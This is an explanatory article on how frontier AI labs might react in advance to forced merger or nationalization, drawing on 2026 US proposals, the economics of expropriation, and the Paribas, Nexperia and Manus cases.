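# How AI labs might react in advance to forced merger or nationalization

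## What forced consolidation of AI labs means and who has proposed it

Forced consolidation of AI labs is a policy under which a government compels rival artificial intelligence companies to combine into one entity under government supervision. It applies to frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The combined entity could be privately or publicly owned. Nationalization differs in that the state takes ownership of a company, with or without its consent, and may leave that company's rivals alone, though people often use the word for both policies. Expropriation is the broader legal term for a state taking private property, whether it pays the owner in full, in part or not at all.

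No government has yet forced a frontier lab to merge with a competitor, so predictions of how the labs would respond must draw on other industries, theory, and the labs' reactions to milder measures. The subject became much less speculative in June 2026, when the US president and a socialist senator publicly supported some public ownership of the leading labs within days of each other.

### What a government would want from a lab

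The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a September 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of the largest models to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, their code, training data, model weights and detailed information about how they trained the system. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. Besides these technical assets, a lab has computing capacity, staff, and contracts with customers and suppliers.

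Some of a lab's assets are much easier to move than others. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training; together with the code, they let anyone with enough computing power run it. They are files, so a lab can send a copy to another country, and a government that seizes the servers cannot be sure it holds the only copy. Training methods are partly in code and documents, which are just as easy to copy, and partly in the heads of researchers, who can resign and take their knowledge with them. A data center stays where it is, along with its chips and grid connection, but a lab that rents capacity from a cloud company can try to rent elsewhere. Contracts bind a particular legal entity and usually cannot be transferred without the other party's agreement.

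This ordering is inferred from the nature of the assets, because no frontier lab has been seized to test it against. If it is right, the part of a lab that a state can most reliably seize is also the part it comes closest to being able to buy on the open market. If a government seized the weights but lost the staff, the weights would soon be worth little. Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears.

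### From reporting duties to full ownership

Seizure is the most extreme of many measures a government could take. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written around June 2026, suggests asking who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release, because a government can gain all these powers without owning anything.

The mildest measure is a reporting requirement. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. Priority access goes further and lets the state see or use a model before others do. President Trump's mid-2026 executive order sets up a voluntary version, a 30-day channel through which labs can show the government a model before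 release. A veto is stronger still, and a government can obtain one through a licensing law or a golden share, a special share that lets its holder block certain decisions. Equity stakes give the state part of the profits and perhaps some votes. A compulsory merger ends competition between the labs, whoever owns the merged company, and full nationalization makes the state the owner.

Along this range, more state ownership does not always mean more state control. A state with a licensing law and no shares has more say over a dangerous model than a state with a small, non-voting stake. This is much of the reason people who study the question expect soft nationalization, in which the state gradually gains control over a lab's decisions while ownership stays private.

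The Cairo Review predicts that the United States would go through three stages before any seizure. In the first, officials monitor the labs through reports and model evaluations. In the second, they set conditions on training runs, releases and the handling of weights. In the third, the labs become part of the defense establishment, with classified projects, secure facilities and government priority over computing hardware. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if all this failed, or after a crisis. One reason it gives is that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no administration could settle quickly. Another is that the government has already overridden a lab's judgment about a release without acquiring any shares, when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's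 Fable 5 model.

China gives the argument some further support. Although Beijing has far more power over its companies than Washington does, The Cairo Review predicts that it will steer its labs rather than seize them, because a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

This forecast, though, assumes a government that is worried but not terrified. Legal and financial obstacles matter less when officials believe national survival is at stake. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It concluded that, as of mid-2026, the United States was "not close to formal nationalization" but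 soft nationalization had already begun.

### The proposals in late 2026

President Trump told reporters on June 5, 2026 that the government might take direct equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that his administration already held stakes in 20 private companies, counting warrants and golden shares, though others contest the figure. Officials disagreed that month about the purpose of stakes in the labs. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* relays a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to seed investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

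The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. Under the bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, AI data centers, AI hardware or advanced robotics would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's portion. Whenever it later issued shares, including to employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. Sanders's office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and expects an annual payout of 5 percent to give each American more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). OpenAI has reportedly suggested a 5 percent federal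 stake, according to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*.

Sanders's bill would make the public half-owner of every large AI lab. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allow. With half the votes, it could block a decision but would fall just short of being able to impose one. The bill also forbids the commission to vote in a way that coordinates companies competing in the same market, so the proposal before Congress that comes closest to nationalization would rule out one route to consolidation.

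The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and members of both parties objected to it. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said it sounded "communist" (Chalfant, 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). Angus King, an independent, warned of a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of a company may hesitate to pass a rule that cuts its profits (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). Mike Rounds, a Republican, feared that the government would tie itself to one company before a better one appeared. That concern hardly applies to this bill, which would take half of every large lab rather than a stake in one favored lab.

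Hawley told Chalfant that he did not want "big government owning Big Tech", but his own bill mentions nationalization. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy that would, among other tasks, develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. (The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can match or exceed human performance across most tasks and could change itself in ways that escape human control.) The Cairo Review attributes the same phrase to a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and describes it as contingency planning. That seems right, because the clause would have officials consider nationalization but gives them no power to carry it out.

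Outside Congress, the proposals differ most in what would trigger a takeover. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not Senator Bernie Sanders) propose that the state take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. Research would move to something like a national laboratory, and the computing operations would become a regulated utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and staff who dislike civil-service pay "can go elsewhere". Two months earlier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they had rejected the senator's proposal for a 50 percent stake but shared his worry about concentrated power. The left is also divided. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls for going beyond half ownership, while Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that a technology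 designed to cheapen labor will still do so under public ownership.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so the sponsors of both bills will have to start again. Sanders plans several AI bills for 2027 and wants a ban on superintelligence, according to McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. He is expected to reintroduce a bill that would pause advanced AI development, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, which relays the news site Axios. The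 report does not mention a new attempt at the ownership bill.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted yes, and Fetterman presumably would not, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The new majority has so far done more for soft nationalization than for public ownership, and the measures that gained most from the election are among the milder proposals. Lau and colleagues describe a reworked House bill with wider incident reporting and audit requirements, and a business group's call for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

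### The case for and against a single project

One argument for merging the labs is that it would reduce racing. A company that fears a rival will build advanced AI first has a reason to skimp on safety work, and a single project would have no domestic rival. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), adds two arguments. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen its lead over China, giving the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level and superintelligent AI. One project might also be easier to protect from theft, because it would have fewer systems to defend and the government's best security. Forethought qualifies all three arguments. For example, regulation could restrain a race between several companies, and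 a single project would attract more determined attacks because it would be a more valuable target.

The main argument against merging the labs is that it would concentrate power. A merged project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems widely. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several labs could be, making it easier for a small group to seize lasting control. A legislature could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but a later government could remove them, whereas a lab with competitors must offer good products to survive. China might respond by centralizing too and trying harder to steal the weights, which would undo much of the gain from pooling. Forethought's best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", though it stresses its uncertainty.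 Its note relies on reasoning rather than data, and the note's firmest advice is to distrust anyone confident that merging would be good.

### The interval between the threat and the act

Both cases compare a world with one project to a world with several. They leave out the months or years when the labs know or suspect that a merger is coming but still operate independently.

People start to change their conduct as soon as they believe a threat of forced consolidation, before any measure is in force. Economists call this an anticipation effect. In March 2026, before either Trump or Sanders had made his proposal, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was speculating in public about nationalization, and the head of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts, was warning that the industry's conduct would bring it about, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will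 Nationalize AI*.

The Sanders bill would leave AI labs room to react in advance. Its text has been public since June 2026, and its tax would take effect 90 days after enactment. The bill includes rules against evasion. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States, unless it had substantial business in its new home country. Share buybacks would not reduce the tax. But a conglomerate would have to split its AI business from the rest, and the tax would fall only on the AI business, which gives managers a reason to leave valuable assets out of it. The bill also would not stop a lab from publishing its model weights before the tax came due, or its researchers from leaving.

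A plan to merge the labs outright would go further than taking half of their shares, because it would threaten each company's existence as a separate organization and its leaders' control over what they have built. A lab that expected a merger could speed up its research, move what it could abroad, fight the plan politically, or publish its weights, after which no government could recall the copies.

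## How the expectation of seizure changes what a firm does

Most of what economists know about how firms behave under threat of seizure comes from studying mines, oil fields and forests. Like an oil company, an AI lab spends heavily for years before it earns much, and it cannot move everything it builds. But its most valuable assets are much easier to move than an oil field, so the lessons need some adjusting.

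### The obsolescing bargain

When a government wants a foreign company to develop an oil field, the company has more bargaining power at first. It has the money and the engineers, the government earns nothing until someone drills, and the company could drill in another country instead. So the government offers good terms, such as a low royalty. The company then spends money on wells and pipelines, which have little value anywhere else. Once the oil is flowing, the government needs the company much less and can raise taxes, rewrite the contract or take the field.

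In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain, in which the deal that persuaded a company to invest goes out of date once the company has invested. A paper on oil assets, *Does the Shadow of Risk Fall on Asset Prices*, quotes John Browne as saying, when he was chief executive of BP, that no contract in oil exploration and production escapes renegotiation. It also quotes an industry newsletter on why the courts offer limited help: a company may win in arbitration but risks losing access to a country's oil if it upsets the government.

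The obsolescing bargain is an example of the hold-up problem, which arises when one party must spend money that pays off only if the other party later keeps its word. Suppose an oil field costs $1 billion to develop and will then bring in $1.6 billion above its running costs. The state asks for $300 million in royalties, which leaves the company a profit of $300 million. After the company has spent its $1 billion, the state raises its demand to $1 billion. The company keeps pumping because it would then collect $600 million and lose $400 million overall, whereas if it walked away it would lose the full $1 billion. A company that expects this will not drill, so the state gets no royalties, even though both sides would have gained from the original deal.

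A lab's data centers are in the same position as the wells. Renting them gives a lab only limited freedom, because labs sign long contracts for computing power. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, puts these commitments at billions or tens of billions of dollars.

A frontier model becomes outdated so quickly that a government that seized one would soon need the lab's staff to build the next, whereas a seized oil field may produce for decades. The staff may be hard to keep, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor and, according to jhallard, a surprising number of the core researchers are already rich enough not to need the job. The lab therefore regains some bargaining power with each new model, which an oil company cannot do with a field it has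 already drilled.

This advantage may not last. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research, and jhallard argues that success would make the labs easier to control. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers tends to fall apart under pressure, while one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research looks more like a defense contractor, which governments have decades of experience dealing with. A government might therefore get what it wants by waiting. If that is right, researchers who oppose a takeover have more leverage now than they will later, which gives them a reason to use it early.

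### What a threatened firm is worth

A simple formula shows how much a threat of seizure costs a firm's owners. Suppose the firm earns a profit *p* every year and investors discount future income at a rate *r*. Without any threat it is worth *p*/*r*, so a firm that earns $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. Now suppose that at the end of each year, after the owners have collected that year's profit, there is a chance *h* that the state seizes the firm. If it does, it pays the owners a share *c* of the firm's unthreatened value. The firm is then worth

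*V* = (*p*/*r*) × (*r* + *hc*) / (*r* + *h*)

This value is the sum of two parts. The first is the profit the owners collect before the seizure. They receive a future profit only if the state has not acted by then, so the risk has the same effect as raising the discount rate from *r* to *r* + *h*, and these profits are worth *p*/(*r* + *h*). The second part is the compensation, *c* × *p*/*r*, which arrives at an unknown date and is therefore worth only *h*/(*r* + *h*) of its face value today. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) uses the same reasoning in its model of investment, but assumes that the owner gets no compensation.

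With a discount rate of 10 percent, a 25 percent yearly chance of seizure and compensation of 40 percent, the formula gives (0.10 + 0.10) / (0.10 + 0.25), or 57 percent. The $100 billion firm is then worth $57 billion, half of it from profits before the seizure and half from the expected compensation. Without compensation it would be worth $29 billion. Full compensation would keep its value at $100 billion, however likely the seizure.

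A firm in this position should move abroad only if it expects to keep more than the same 57 percent of its unthreatened value there, after paying for the move and replacing whatever it leaves behind. If it expected no compensation at home, the threshold would be 30 percent. If it expected full compensation, it would have to be worth more abroad than it would be at home with no threat of seizure.

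The threat of seizure reduces a lab's value more if its profits lie mostly in the future. Suppose a firm will earn nothing for five years and $10 billion a year after that. With a 25 percent chance of seizure each year, it has a 24 percent chance of still being independent when the profits begin. On the same compensation terms as before, its owners keep 44 percent of what the firm would be worth without the threat, rather than the earlier 57 percent. With no compensation, they keep 7 percent. A young lab would therefore accept worse conditions abroad than an established company would.

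The firm's value also depends heavily on how the state defines compensation. In the example, the state pays 40 percent of what the firm would have been worth without the threat. If it instead paid 40 percent of the market price on the day of seizure, which the threat would already have lowered, the established firm would be worth $40 billion rather than $57 billion.

The formula also includes only money, but the people who run the labs want other things too. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. Full compensation would remove the owners' financial reason to act early, but founders who care mainly about how AI gets built would still have a reason to, because they would lose control over that in a takeover.

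### Why a threat can make a firm speed up

A firm that stays must decide how hard to work its assets while it still has them. If the owner of oil or coal in the ground expects climate policy to tighten gradually, it makes sense to sell more now, because later sales will bring in less money. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, argues that a policy of this kind can speed up the warming it aims to prevent, an effect he calls the green paradox. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Sinn also attributes overly rapid extraction to insecure property rights and recommends making those rights more secure.

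Sinn's argument is theoretical, but two later studies support it with market data. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, used a prediction market in which people bet on whether the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill of 2009–2010, would pass. When the odds of passage rose, the price of oil futures fell, which is consistent with producers planning to sell more oil before the limits took effect. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passage would have raised global oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 percent. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that coal futures gained when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in 2010, apparently because people stored more coal. He estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions by April 2010. The bill never became law, so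 any such effect came from the expectation alone. But both studies infer what producers did from prices, which is weaker evidence than observing it directly.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied what landowners actually did. The Act forbids American landowners to damage the habitat of a protected species living on their land, but it does not restrict owners of suitable forest that the species has not yet reached. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, and a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. An owner with woodpeckers nearby could legally avoid that risk by cutting the trees before the birds arrived. In Lueck and Michael's model, an owner does this when the chance of regulation, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of cutting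 early.

They tested the model on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, which government surveyors had visited in the mid-1980s and again around 1990, and counted the known woodpecker colonies around each plot. With no colonies within 15 miles, a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut between the surveys. With 171 colonies, the average for the area with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9 percent. Having many colonies nearby rather than few lowered the age at which owners cut their trees by 2.5 to 3.3 years.

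The average effect is modest, but it may hide large changes by a few owners. Lueck and Michael note that a drop of three years would result if a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years rather than 70. One landowner, Ben Cone, went from 80 years to 40. The effect was not statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles, possibly because the act already prevented some of those owners from cutting. They also could not tell whether the act had destroyed more habitat than it saved. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

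Milder rules seem to have reduced the early cutting. In the 1990s the government roughly halved the area of old pine that owners had to protect for each colony. It also began to exempt owners from future restrictions if they protected the birds they already had. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), a draft follow-up, found little early cutting in that decade. The later data came from a different and less detailed survey, so the comparison is rough.

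A long gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it can produce a much bigger rush to act before enforcement begins. Lueck and Michael report that when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months.

### Why a threat can make a firm slow down

Unlike logging, which takes little equipment, oil production requires a company to pay for exploration, wells and pipelines before it can sell anything. The threat of seizure gives the company a reason to pump its existing wells faster and also a reason not to drill new ones. Economists had mostly expected the first effect to be stronger, according to *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, but the evidence is mixed.

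Bohn and Deacon scored how secure property was in each country, using its type of government and its record of revolutions, purges and other upheavals. They weighted each factor by how well it predicted the country's overall rate of investment. Then they tested whether the score also predicted what happened to oil and forests.

| For each standard deviation of extra security | Difference |
|---|---|
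| Oil wells drilled | 46 percent more |
| Oil output relative to known reserves | 25 percent more |
| Change in forest area over five years | 2.32 percentage points better |

Where ownership was insecure, people cleared forests faster but extracted oil more slowly. The difference for forests was about half the average change in the sample. The published version of the study, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also reports a significant effect on both resources.

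These results come from comparing safe countries with risky ones, which differ in many other ways. When Bohn and Deacon controlled for everything fixed about each country, the effects on oil were no longer significant. They also found that in Iran, Iraq and Oman, where the risk of losing ownership was high and varied over time, oil production sped up as that risk rose. Their model can explain both findings. In the short run, a company pumps its existing wells harder, but over the longer run it invests less in new equipment and output suffers.

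A frontier lab would face the same two pressures. The threat of seizure gives it a reason to quickly get as much as possible out of the computing power, money and trained models it already has. But it also needs new data centers and funding to stay at the frontier, and the threat makes these harder to justify. The oil model therefore suggests that a lab would speed up and then slow down, with the timing depending on how long it could manage without new investment. Nobody has tested this inference on AI labs.

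### Whether the threat alone could ruin a lab

In jhallard's view, the slowdown could come quickly. He starts from a real dispute in February 2026, when the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service and then designated the company a supply chain risk. In his scenario, a similar dispute escalates until the government forces the lab to produce a version of its model that no longer refuses certain military and surveillance tasks. Work slows down, and three or four senior people leave within a month.

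Then investors start to worry that the state could requisition the technology they are paying for. The labs are valued at about 25 times their revenue and are far from profitable, so they have to keep raising money. A lower valuation makes that harder, and a lab that cannot raise money may be unable to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government, which has not yet seized anything, offers loan guarantees in return for board seats and slows the lab further with paperwork and security clearances. Employees' shares lose their value, more employees leave, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

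jhallard calls this a thought experiment rather than a prediction, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He gives no figures on how investors reacted to the real dispute. The scenario is also not quite about the threat alone, since the government has already forced the lab to retrain a model before the money dries up. And investors would have much less reason to panic if they expected good compensation. A lab with strong demand for its products could probably raise money despite some political risk.

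A forced merger of all the labs would also have different effects from pressure on one of them. In the scenario, staff and customers can go to American competitors. If every frontier lab were merged, a researcher who wanted to avoid this would have to go abroad, join a smaller company or leave the field, so more researchers might stay. But investors would have reason to value every lab lower at once, and jhallard thinks this could happen even if the government had moved against only one.

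### When each response pays

A lab has a reason to race the other labs if its position on the day of the merger will decide who leads the merged entity or how much its owners receive. But it can race only if the computing power and money it already has are enough, since a data center that takes three years to build will not help if the merger comes in one.

Leaving makes sense when the lab expects poor compensation at home and can take most of its value with it. In the earlier example, it needed to keep more than 57 percent. The lab could move its weights and any willing researchers, but it might struggle to keep that much value if it lost its data centers and American customers. It would also need a new country that would not seize the lab itself and that the United States could not pressure into handing it back.

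Publishing the weights is hard to justify financially, because the lab gives away something it could have sold or been compensated for. The cost is small only if the model is nearly obsolete or the lab expects to get almost nothing for it. A lab's leaders might still publish the weights to keep the government from having sole control of the model.

Political resistance looks attractive under a much wider range of conditions. If lobbying reduced the yearly chance of seizure from 25 percent to 5 percent, the $100 billion firm in the example would be worth $80 billion instead of $57 billion. It could spend billions on lobbying and still gain, while continuing to race or preparing to leave. The financial gain disappears if the owners expect full compensation, but leaders who want to keep control would still have a reason to resist.

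Owners who expect to lose from a seizure invest less in projects that take a long time to pay back. This applies much more to a new data center than to another month of research on existing chips. The lab's managers may not get to choose, because outside investors can decline to fund the next round. A lab could then be racing with its existing data centers while its investors refuse to pay for new ones.

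## How firms have moved assets out of a government's reach

In 1981, when a new French government was about to nationalize Paribas, the bank's chairman put part of the business out of the state's reach. Governments intervened at the chipmaker Nexperia and the AI start-up Manus because they believed that technology was leaving the country. Neither firm faced nationalization, so these cases are better evidence of how states respond than of what firms do when they expect a seizure.

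### How Paribas lost its Swiss bank on purpose

In *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal*, Brooks (1981) describes Paribas as the world's ninth-largest finance bank, with interests in 44 countries. In May 1981, François Mitterrand, a Socialist who had promised to nationalize the large private banks, won the French presidency.

The French bank Paribas had worried about nationalization for years. In the late 1970s, when a left-wing government seemed likely, its board set up ventures in Spain, Italy, West Germany and England to move as much capital as possible out of French jurisdiction, according to *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, a company history. The conservatives then won the election, and the danger passed.

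In 1981 the chairman, Pierre Moussa, first tried to negotiate. He proposed moving the international business into a separate company, only 20 percent state-owned, and argued that clients in America, Asia and the Arab countries would leave a state-owned bank. His foreign partners supported him. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that the British bank S.G. Warburg and a large Hong Kong finance company, Sun Hung Kai, intended to end their partnerships with a nationalized Paribas. Moderate ministers accepted Moussa's plan, but the bill that went to parliament on September 17 covered the whole group, with only a promise to sell the foreign holdings later.

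The bill would take the shares of the French parent company, which would give the state everything the parent controlled. To keep Paribas Suisse, the group's Swiss bank, out of the state's hands, Moussa had to end the parent's control of it before the law took effect. The group's structure made this easier, because the parent held all its important foreign subsidiaries through other companies in the group. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission spéciale* (Fourcade, Chérioux and Dailly, 1981) reprints the company documents that show this, which Paribas gave to a Senate committee.

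According to Brooks, Moussa first transferred formal ownership of almost $200 million of international assets from the French parent to Paribas Suisse. A group of investors then bought 60 percent of Paribas Suisse through Pargesa, a Swiss holding company. The French national library's record *Documents sur Pargesa Holding SA* says Pargesa was created to receive Paribas's Belgian and Swiss assets.

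The buyers were friendly to Paribas. They included Power Corporation of Canada, in which Paribas had a minority stake, and A.G. Becker, a New York investment bank of which Paribas owned more than 20 percent. *Demise*, a former executive's history of the Becker firm on agbecker.us, also lists the Belgian company Frère-Bourgeois and Volvo's finance arm.

The bid became public in October 1981, at a price of about $420 million. The finance minister, Jacques Delors, made Moussa announce that Paribas opposed it. Pargesa bought its 60 percent anyway. According to Brooks, it could do so because Moussa had already moved the Swiss shares from the French parent to other subsidiaries. The Swiss banking regulator still had to approve the sale, but no French official had the power to stop it.

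The group's stake in Paribas Suisse fell from 72.1 percent at the end of 1980 to 40 percent by November 1981. Its stake in Cobepa, a Belgian holding company, fell from 59.6 to 35 percent. Paribas Suisse held another 25.9 percent of Cobepa, so the group apparently lost control of Cobepa by losing control of Paribas Suisse.

The state lost less than the uproar suggested. By the company's own figures, 54.2 percent of Paribas's income came from abroad in 1980, and the share would have been 52.2 percent with the reduced stakes, although Brooks puts the Swiss subsidiary at nearly 40 percent of the company's international holdings. Pargesa also paid for what it bought, so if the price was fair, the state lost control of a bank but not much money.

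### What the French government did about it

Prime Minister Pierre Mauroy said Moussa had "the mentality of an emigrant", a reference to the aristocrats who fled the French Revolution. Moussa's board disowned him, and he resigned on October 21. Three of the directors ran companies the state was also about to take over, which may have made them reluctant to defend him.

On November 9 prosecutors charged Moussa with currency violations and with defrauding a client, offenses that carried up to five years in prison. The charges came from a customs raid a year earlier, not from the Swiss sale. The raid had turned up 450 secret Swiss accounts and a client's gold coins, worth $6.75 million, that the bank had allegedly smuggled to Canada. Banks normally settled such cases quietly by paying a fine. According to The Spectator (1981), French banks did commonly break the exchange rules for rich clients,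 though not by smuggling gold. Brooks writes that the government could find nothing illegal in the Swiss sale, but that French business and media sources said anger over it was the real motive for the charges. agbecker.us reports that Moussa and his colleagues were later acquitted on all charges, though it wrongly ties the case to the sale of the subsidiaries.

In December a group of Communist senators called for a 21-member inquiry that would, among other things, propose ways to cancel the effects of the transfers (Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues, 1981, *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*). In the end the state-owned bank recovered its position by negotiating with the buyers.

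The nationalization law took effect in February 1982. That month Paribas, which held 47.5 percent of the Swiss bank, signed an agreement with Pargesa to manage the bank jointly, according to a 1984 report by the French Sénat. In May 1984 Pargesa sold Paribas another 22.5 percent, raising its stake to 70 percent, but Paribas had to accept that Pargesa would keep an equal say in running the bank. Paribas also remained the largest shareholder in Cobepa, with 37 percent. The exit had therefore kept the Swiss bank out of the state's sole control, but the state still held most of the bank's shares through Paribas.

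### Whether Paribas needed to do it

Jacques de Fouchier, who succeeded Moussa as head of the bank, told the Senate committee in November 1981 that the remaining foreign business was in danger too. Many partnership contracts allowed one partner to buy back its shares if the other changed owners. He was more worried that shareholders might ask foreign courts to freeze Paribas's assets abroad, on the grounds that a French law had no force there. He thought judges would probably agree if they considered the compensation unfair.

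The bill offered 226.86 francs a share for Paribas, about 37 percent of the company's own estimate of 608 francs and close to the 40 percent in the earlier example of a threatened firm. The American bank Merrill Lynch valued the shares even higher, at between 674 and 754 francs. Judging from these figures, the bill's formula gave half the weight to the stock price and a quarter each to net assets and profits. It counted only the assets and profits on the parent company's books, which left out much of the subsidiaries' value. Using the whole group's accounts would have raised the result to 298 francs. France's Constitutional Council rejected these compensation rules in January 1982, and the final law was more generous.

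The collapse that Moussa and de Fouchier feared did not happen. Warburg ended its cross-shareholdings with Paribas in 1983, although both sides said they would keep working together, and Sun Hung Kai stayed. Becker's chief executive had said in September 1981 that his firm would seek to end the relationship as quickly as possible if the French state became a shareholder, but by May 1984 state-owned Paribas had bought all of Becker. Paribas also opened new branches in Cairo, Turin, Miami and Chicago between 1982 and 1984.

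Suez, the other great French financial group, was nationalized under the same law but did not sell control of its foreign bank beforehand. That bank, Indosuez, operated in 60 countries and had more than 7,000 of its roughly 11,000 staff abroad. The French Senate found that nationalization had done little harm to this business. The main exception was Malaysia, which did not allow foreign states to own banks, so Indosuez had to reduce its holding there to 30 percent. The finding is more credible because the Senate's majority opposed the nationalizations and had a motive to report damage.

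The threats to leave therefore look partly like bargaining, and AI labs that warn of losing customers or staff under state control may also be exaggerating. But a bank's clients could carry on much as before under a state owner that promised continuity, whereas a government that merged AI labs to slow them down or restrict their models would be promising change.

### Nexperia: when a government moves first

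Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has controlled it since 2019. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. The government alleged that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was improperly moving technology, money and production capacity out of Europe. Wingtech denied wrongdoing.

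The order let the Dutch minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, and for a year it barred the company from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without permission. The state did not take any shares. The public learned of the order only on October 12.

Some of Nexperia's European executives asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles disputes within companies, to intervene, and it went further than the minister had. By October 7 it had suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it.

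The Dutch authorities now controlled the parent company and its European factories, but not the supply chain. Nexperia made most of its chips on silicon wafers in Europe, then sent the wafers to China for cutting and packaging. On October 4 China's commerce ministry barred the Chinese unit from exporting finished products. The unit told its staff they did not have to follow instructions from the Dutch headquarters, and the European side stopped sending it wafers. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America.

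China began allowing exports again in November, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19, less than two months after issuing it. The court's separate measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into the company's management and left Zhang suspended.

The French government had also taken over a parent company and found that a foreign subsidiary no longer answered to it, because the subsidiary had new owners. Nexperia's Chinese unit had kept the same owners, but Beijing's control over the territory was enough to stop the unit from answering to its parent.

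### Manus: when the people are the asset

Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and others founded Manus in China. Its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision, attracted worldwide attention in March 2025. That summer the founders moved the headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and laid off much of the Chinese staff. In December Meta agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

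Manus had good commercial reasons to leave China, because a Chinese company had trouble raising American money and using American models. It was not fleeing nationalization, but it moved its legal home, its code and its most important people to another country and then found a powerful foreign owner, as a lab hoping to escape its government would do.

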